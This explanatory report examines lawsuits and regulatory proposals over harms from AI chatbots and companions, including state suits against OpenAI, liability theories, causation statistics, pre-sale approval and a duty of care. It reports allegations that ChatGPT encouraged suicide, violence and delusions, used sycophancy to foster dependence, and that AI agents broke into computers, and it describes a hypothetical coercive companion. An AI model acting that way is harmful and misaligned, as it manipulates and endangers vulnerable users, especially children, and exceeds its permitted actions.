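The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They say ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get round. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Other claims concern children's data and AI agents that broke into computers.

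OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and no trial has tested either side's account.

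These suits rely on consumer protection law, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. They can argue that the company misled its customers. But a company can stop misleading people by making more modest claims, without improving its product. The states therefore want court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida's suit, filed in June, also alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, PPC Land reports. In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert.

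Each legal theory gives a provider a different reason to act:

| Legal theory | What the plaintiff generally has to prove | A cheap way for the provider to protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer design was feasible, and this caused the injury | Change the chatbot, or exclude the people most at risk |
| Failure to warn | The company should have warned of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Add a warning |
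| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Do what other careful companies do |
| Consumer deception | The company misled its customers | Make more modest claims |

A settlement can go further than any of these. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to end a trial and settle claims by nearly every state. Fortune notes that the measures bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

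Private plaintiffs also continue to sue. Bernard and Hendrix count four suits filed in San Francisco on the same day, and Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs, says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. A single California proceeding now covers many of the group's earlier suits, but Florida and the eight other states are suing in nine separate court systems, which could rule differently on the same chatbot.

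### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Under most of these theories, the plaintiff has to show that the injury probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. Families who sue over a chatbot have a record of what the product did to the victim, which people who sue over polluted water rarely have. But a chat log can't show what would have happened with a better chatbot. Garcia alleged that Character.AI damaged her son's mental health. A defendant could answer that the son used the chatbot so much because his mental health was already poor, and surveys of loneliness have found that people turn to chatbots when they feel isolated.

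Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter, because suicide is rare. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers kill themselves in a year, and that using an AI companion raises this to 12. Among two million teenage users, the companion would cause 40 deaths a year. Researchers would have to follow more than four million teenagers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the British trial had about 2,000 people in all.

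Even with perfect statistics, a family might lose in court. Of every 12 users who died, 10 would have died anyway, so the chance that the companion caused any particular death would be one in six. A civil court generally requires a chance of more than one in two. If they relied on the statistics alone, all 40 families could lose, even though the company had caused 40 deaths. The statistics could meet the threshold only if the companion more than doubled the risk, a test that American courts have sometimes applied to drugs and chemicals.

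A lawsuit over a death can be much stronger when the chat log shows that the chatbot wrote something shocking shortly beforehand. That gives providers a good reason to prevent such messages. They have less reason to worry about someone who slowly loses touch with friends, because that person has no single message to show a jury and may not have an injury that the law recognises.

Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the known deaths don't establish that companion chatbots generally cause such deaths. They treat them as "sentinel events", which reveal plausible ways for serious harm to occur. A regulator can reasonably act on such a warning, but a court deciding who caused a particular death needs more evidence.

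### Proof of safety before sale

Bernstein's proposal avoids the problem by making the provider prove that its product is safe. In a policy brief published in May 2026 by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Bernstein compares AI companions to drugs and medical devices, which need approval before sale. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would base that decision on the product's effect on health instead.

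Before launch, a provider would have to show that its companion operates within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Bernstein doesn't say what evidence would be enough, and some of these requirements are much easier to test than others.

Guardrails are the easiest to test. The provider could run thousands of conversations with simulated users, as outside researchers have done with delusional and suicidal characters, and let the regulator write some of the scenarios. These tests would show how the chatbot responds, but not whether anyone is safer as a result.

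To test for excessive use or displacement, the provider would have to run a trial on people. No trial can prove that an effect is zero, so the regulator would have to decide how much displacement to accept. If it chose a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size of the change in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks, a provider would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to rule out a larger effect. A big company could run that trial in a few months. But Bernstein is most worried about children's social development, and measuring that before launch would mean waiting for the children to grow up.

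OpenAI also replaces ChatGPT's default model so often that a model might be out of use by the time it passed a year-long trial. If every update needed a new trial, the rule would delay safety fixes along with other changes.

Because AI products change after launch, Bernstein proposes continuing to monitor them and allowing a regulator to recall them. Providers would have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as in how many hours people spend with an AI companion. The regulator could order a recall if a company refused to act, though in other industries the threat of an order is usually enough to make companies recall products voluntarily. Recalls suit chatbots well because the provider can change every copy remotely, as carmakers now do to fix some software faults. OpenAI did much the same when it withdrew its sycophantic update within days, although no regulator could have forced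 it to.

The reporting part of the proposal seems more practical than approval before sale. A regulator with reports from every provider could compare millions of users and notice a problem that no single family could prove. Bernstein points out that companies already collect much of this data for their own purposes. The data would still have to be good enough to distinguish harm caused by a chatbot from harm that led people to use one. The most useful reports would also draw on very private conversations.

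Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companions for minors are really recalls, because a company can return to the market after redesigning its product. That fits New York's 2026 law, which lists features that a provider can remove. It fits the GUARD Act less well, because a recall needs a standard that the repaired product can meet, and the act would keep minors away from even a companion that had passed every safety test.

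Approval would be hard on small providers, who can't spread the cost of a trial across hundreds of millions of users. Bernstein replies that without a common standard, a company that builds a less addictive product loses users to its rivals. That is a good argument for a minimum standard, but it could leave only the largest companies in business. A regulator could set lighter requirements for a product with few users and add to them as it grows, much as China's rules require a new assessment when a product reaches one million registered users.

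Delaying approval also harms people, but they are much harder to identify. In one study that Bernstein cites in a footnote, 3% of participants reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Self-reports can't establish that it saved anyone, but anyone it did save would never appear in a lawsuit. A regulator gets blamed for approving a harmful companion, but hardly anyone complains when a helpful one never reaches the market. Bernstein's framework would be fairer if providers could submit evidence of benefits as well as harms.

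### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care for providers of AI companions. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, but doesn't specify what those steps are. They want the duty to go beyond managing a fixed set of risks and require providers to show empathy and responsiveness, because these companies increasingly control an intimate part of their users' lives. They call the duty a first step towards limiting that power.

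Unlike a list of prohibitions, a duty of care covers conduct nobody thought to ban. New York's law, for example, may not cover a chatbot that answers "good night" with another question. Under a duty of care, liability would depend on whether the provider knew that such replies kept people awake and could easily have stopped the chatbot from giving them.

American courts sometimes decide what is reasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If B is smaller than P × L, the company should have taken the precaution. Suppose that a change to a chatbot would cost five million dollars a year and prevent one death, which the court values at ten million. Leaving the chatbot unchanged would be negligent. But the burden should also include what millions of other users lose if the change makes the chatbot colder, and nobody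 knows P. The formula is more useful for showing that a company should have made a cheap fix for a known danger than for deciding how warm a chatbot should be.

Negligence law already imposes a duty of care in many situations, and Conway accepted one in the Setzer case. But a regulator could enforce a statutory duty before anyone died, and that duty could cover emotional dependence, for which few people could sue successfully. To comply, a provider would probably need records showing that it had looked for foreseeable problems, tested its chatbot in long conversations and fixed what it found.

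The drawback of a duty of care is that a small company may not find out what counted as reasonable until it has lost a case. "Empathy" is also harder to prove in court than a missing crisis referral. Published guidance could help, for instance by making a plain answer to "good night" a minimum expected of every provider. The duty would then work alongside lists like New York's instead of replacing them.

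### What family law could add

The legal scholar Clare Huntington has proposed drawing on family law to regulate AI companions. Family courts have experience judging relationships as a whole, which suits a harm that develops over hundreds of messages. England, for example, makes it a crime to repeatedly control or coerce a partner or relative, even if no single act would be criminal. A chatbot that demanded fidelity, belittled a user's friends and made its affection conditional would show a similar pattern.

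Family law also deals with how relationships end. By analogy, a provider that retired a companion might have to give users notice and let them keep their conversations. This would have helped the people who lost their Qwen characters with six days' warning.

The comparison has limits. Unlike a human partner, who has their own feelings and rights, a provider has a commercial interest and runs millions of these relationships at once. A family court can spend months on one couple, but nobody could do that for every user, so a regulator would have to turn the idea into tests of a provider's system. A court would also have to read months of private messages to judge a single relationship. Family law is probably more useful for deciding what counts as mistreatment than for deciding who should enforce the rules.

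### How providers respond to the threat of paying

The main argument for liability is that the provider has the most information. It holds the conversations and can test on a small group of users whether retraining, a filter or an age limit prevents more harm. Lawmakers have to guess, and their guess may be out of date by the time the law takes effect. A provider that expects to pay for harm can also choose a measure that no law mentions, such as OpenAI's short safety notes from earlier conversations.

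A provider will still choose what reduces its own costs, which may not be what helps users most. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT less than six weeks after the Raine family sued, though it may have begun the work earlier. Character.AI, which several families had sued, barred teenagers from its open-ended chats. The difference makes commercial sense, because teenagers were about a tenth of Character.AI's users and the source of its worst legal trouble, while OpenAI had much more to lose by turning young people away. OpenAI also couldn't exclude every vulnerable adult, so it could reach them only by improving the chatbot.

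Liability is therefore most likely to make providers improve their products when the people at risk are too numerous or too hard to identify to exclude, and when a court can recognise a safer design. Other companies' products can be evidence that a safer design was possible. If one popular chatbot reliably refuses to confirm a delusion, competing providers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have built a safer one.

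If courts accept a warning as enough, providers will add warnings, which cost almost nothing, without changing the chatbot. American product law generally guards against this, since a warning doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have made the product safer. That rule doesn't apply to claims for failure to warn or deception, which is a reason not to rely on those claims alone.

Liability can also affect companies that supply AI providers. Garcia alleged that Google supplied technology and computing that Character.AI depended on, and Conway let her argue that Google was liable as a component maker. Goldman fears that companies will respond by refusing to let outside developers build on their models. They might instead require those developers to meet a standard of behaviour, as OpenAI's rule on real-world ties already does. A small developer would lose some freedom but might get a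 safer model than it could train on its own.

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay damages. The winning bid for the bankrupt Character.AI was $24.7 million, which one large verdict could exceed. A tiny app company with no assets has even less to lose from a lawsuit. Lawmakers could require providers to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to check how a chatbot behaves before covering it. But with so little data on rare harms, they might charge small companies more than they could afford.
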